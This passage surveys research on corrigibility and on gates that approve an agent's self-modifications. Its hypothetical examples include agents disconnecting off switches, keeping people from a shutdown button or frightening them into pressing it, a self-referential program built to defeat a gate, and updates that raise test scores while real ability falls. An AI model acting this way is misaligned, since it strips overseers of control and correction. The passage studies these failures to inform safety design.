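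Other researchers have tried to get corrigibility without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specially designed utilities guarantees it in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Hudson converts an existing goal into a corrigible one. The conversion lets the agent reject any change to its goal without penalty. The agent's reward for an action is the value it would expect under the original goal if it rejected changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It considers only this immediate reward.

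Suppose a task is worth 10, disconnecting the off switch costs 1, and the overseers would otherwise stop the agent half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject changes | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept changes | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disconnect the switch, reject changes | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect the switch, accept changes | 9 | 9.1 |

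Under the converted goal, the agent does best by leaving the switch alone and accepting changes. Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance as long as nobody asks for a change, and tests the method in two simple simulated worlds. The method covers only changes that arrive through channels the designers have defined as proper, and interfering with those channels must leave the agent worse off. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses the best action under its reward, so the guarantee does not extend to an agent that miscalculates the values in the table.

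### Programs that approve changes

When an agent proposes changes to its own code, its designers may let another program decide which to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a *gate* and proves that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

To see why, give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise a score of 0. Suppose the current program, p, scores 0. Someone who knows the gate's code can write a candidate replacement, q, that does the following:

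1. Run the gate to find out whether it would let q replace p.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

The candidate q has to refer to its own code, which it can do by much the same method that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

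Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate. An ordinary program could calculate the gate's exact probability of accepting each candidate and accept those above one half, which would give a perfect gate after all. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A program that only has to pick one improvement from a stream of proposals fails for a similar reason.

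These theorems concern the worst case and don't rule out useful self-improvement. A gate can also easily avoid one of the two errors. For example, a gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. Moser and colleagues add that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human. That leaves room for human oversight, but it doesn't show that the human will judge correctly.

The guarantee holds again if the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and scores each program only on what it does within a fixed number of steps. The gate can then run each candidate up to the limit and pick one that scores higher than the current program. Running the gate takes longer than the candidate q's time limit, so q scores 0 and no longer undermines the guarantee.

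But the gate now guarantees only a higher test score. Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another, and the gate accepts the update because it correctly determines that the test score will rise. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

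This is probably a more serious worry in practice than q, because it doesn't require anyone to write a program that gets past the gate. An ordinary effort to make software faster could have the same effect. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some to modify their own code, and tests the new versions to decide which to keep. The agents can't change the procedure that selects them and maintains the archive, so a fault in an agent's reasoning can't spread to that procedure.

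Some later systems give up part of this separation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This measure is more long-term than a single test, but it is still based on test performance.

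### Changes that come with proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design in which anyone, including a language model, can propose a change, but the proposal must include a proof that the change satisfies a stated policy. A small, independent program checks the proof.

Amin's example is an *interpreter*, a program that runs other programs. Users can modify the interpreter while it is running, but the policy allows only changes that leave existing results alone. One accepted change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply what follows. The expression (2 3 4), which had no value before, now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because nobody can prove that it follows the policy.

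A small checker helps because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proposer can search by any method, even a faulty one. If its reasoning goes wrong, the checker will find a line that doesn't follow and reject the proposal. The inverter could safely propose changes this way, even though its opinion of them would be worthless. The designers then have to vouch only for the checker, not the whole agent, and the checker may be short enough for people to read.

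However, the system misses improvements that nobody can prove. For the simple score above, Moser and colleagues show that any sound checker misses infinitely many of them. Proving that a change is an improvement requires proving that the current program scores 0, but for some programs that run forever, no proof exists that they do.

A proof checker may also have a fault in its own code, as Lean's kernel did. Using a second checker reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A checker also can't verify that its axioms are true, so one that used Solovay's system E would accept a proof that PA is inconsistent.

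The proof may also establish the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer types (2 3 4) when she means (+ 2 3 4). The original interpreter would have reported an error, but the modified one returns 24 where she wanted 9. The proof is still valid and the change satisfies Amin's policy, which didn't mention error messages. No proof checker can determine whether a policy covers everything the people who wrote it cared about.

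Amin's design also allows changes to the policy if another gate one level up approves them. Someone still has to choose the policy at the highest level in use. A single checker would run into the Löbian obstacle if it had to prove all its successor's proofs sound before approving the successor.

### What a correction channel needs from the agent

A human overseer or an automatic checker can help only if the agent doesn't block the correction. Carey's hard-wired order to stop works only in certain states, and an agent that can reach its goal another way has a reason to avoid those states. If the designers offered a large reward for shutting down, agents whose reasoning is sound would shut down too.

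Designers could instead give the agent, when it shuts down, the utility it would have expected from continuing to run. This works if avoiding the shutdown button would leave the agent worse off. But if the agent could gain even slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps by using its parts for something else, it would do so.

An agent can also leave the channel for correction open but manipulate the people who use it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an agent that is supposed to follow instructions until someone presses a button, and then shut down cleanly. Its designers score it on the first goal if nobody presses the button and on the second if somebody does. Suppose it expects a score of 10 for following instructions and 8 for shutting down. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button, even though the button still works. If a setback lowers the expected score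 for following instructions to 5, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. The designers could rescale the scores to make them equal, but the next setback would make them unequal again.

Tests can suffer the same kind of distortion. Moser and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict the gate's decisions may learn to pass the gate without improving at what the gate is meant to measure.

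Finally, the agent may receive a correction intact but misinterpret it. Carey's agent with the sign error treats an order to stop as a mistake, and the second bookkeeper treats the extra 10 in the till as a customer's overpayment. Both interpret the correction using the rules that need correcting, even though neither resists it.

A mechanism that acts on the agent directly avoids this problem. Carey recommends a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its goals, its prior and its list of actions are all wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible, but the proposals for rewarding shutdown show how hard it is to get the incentives right. Arbital's entry likewise recommends specific safeguards such as a suspend button, with a general disposition to accept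 correction as a backup.

After overseers stop an agent, they still have to find the fault and change the rule, and the agent has to leave the new rule in place when they restart it.
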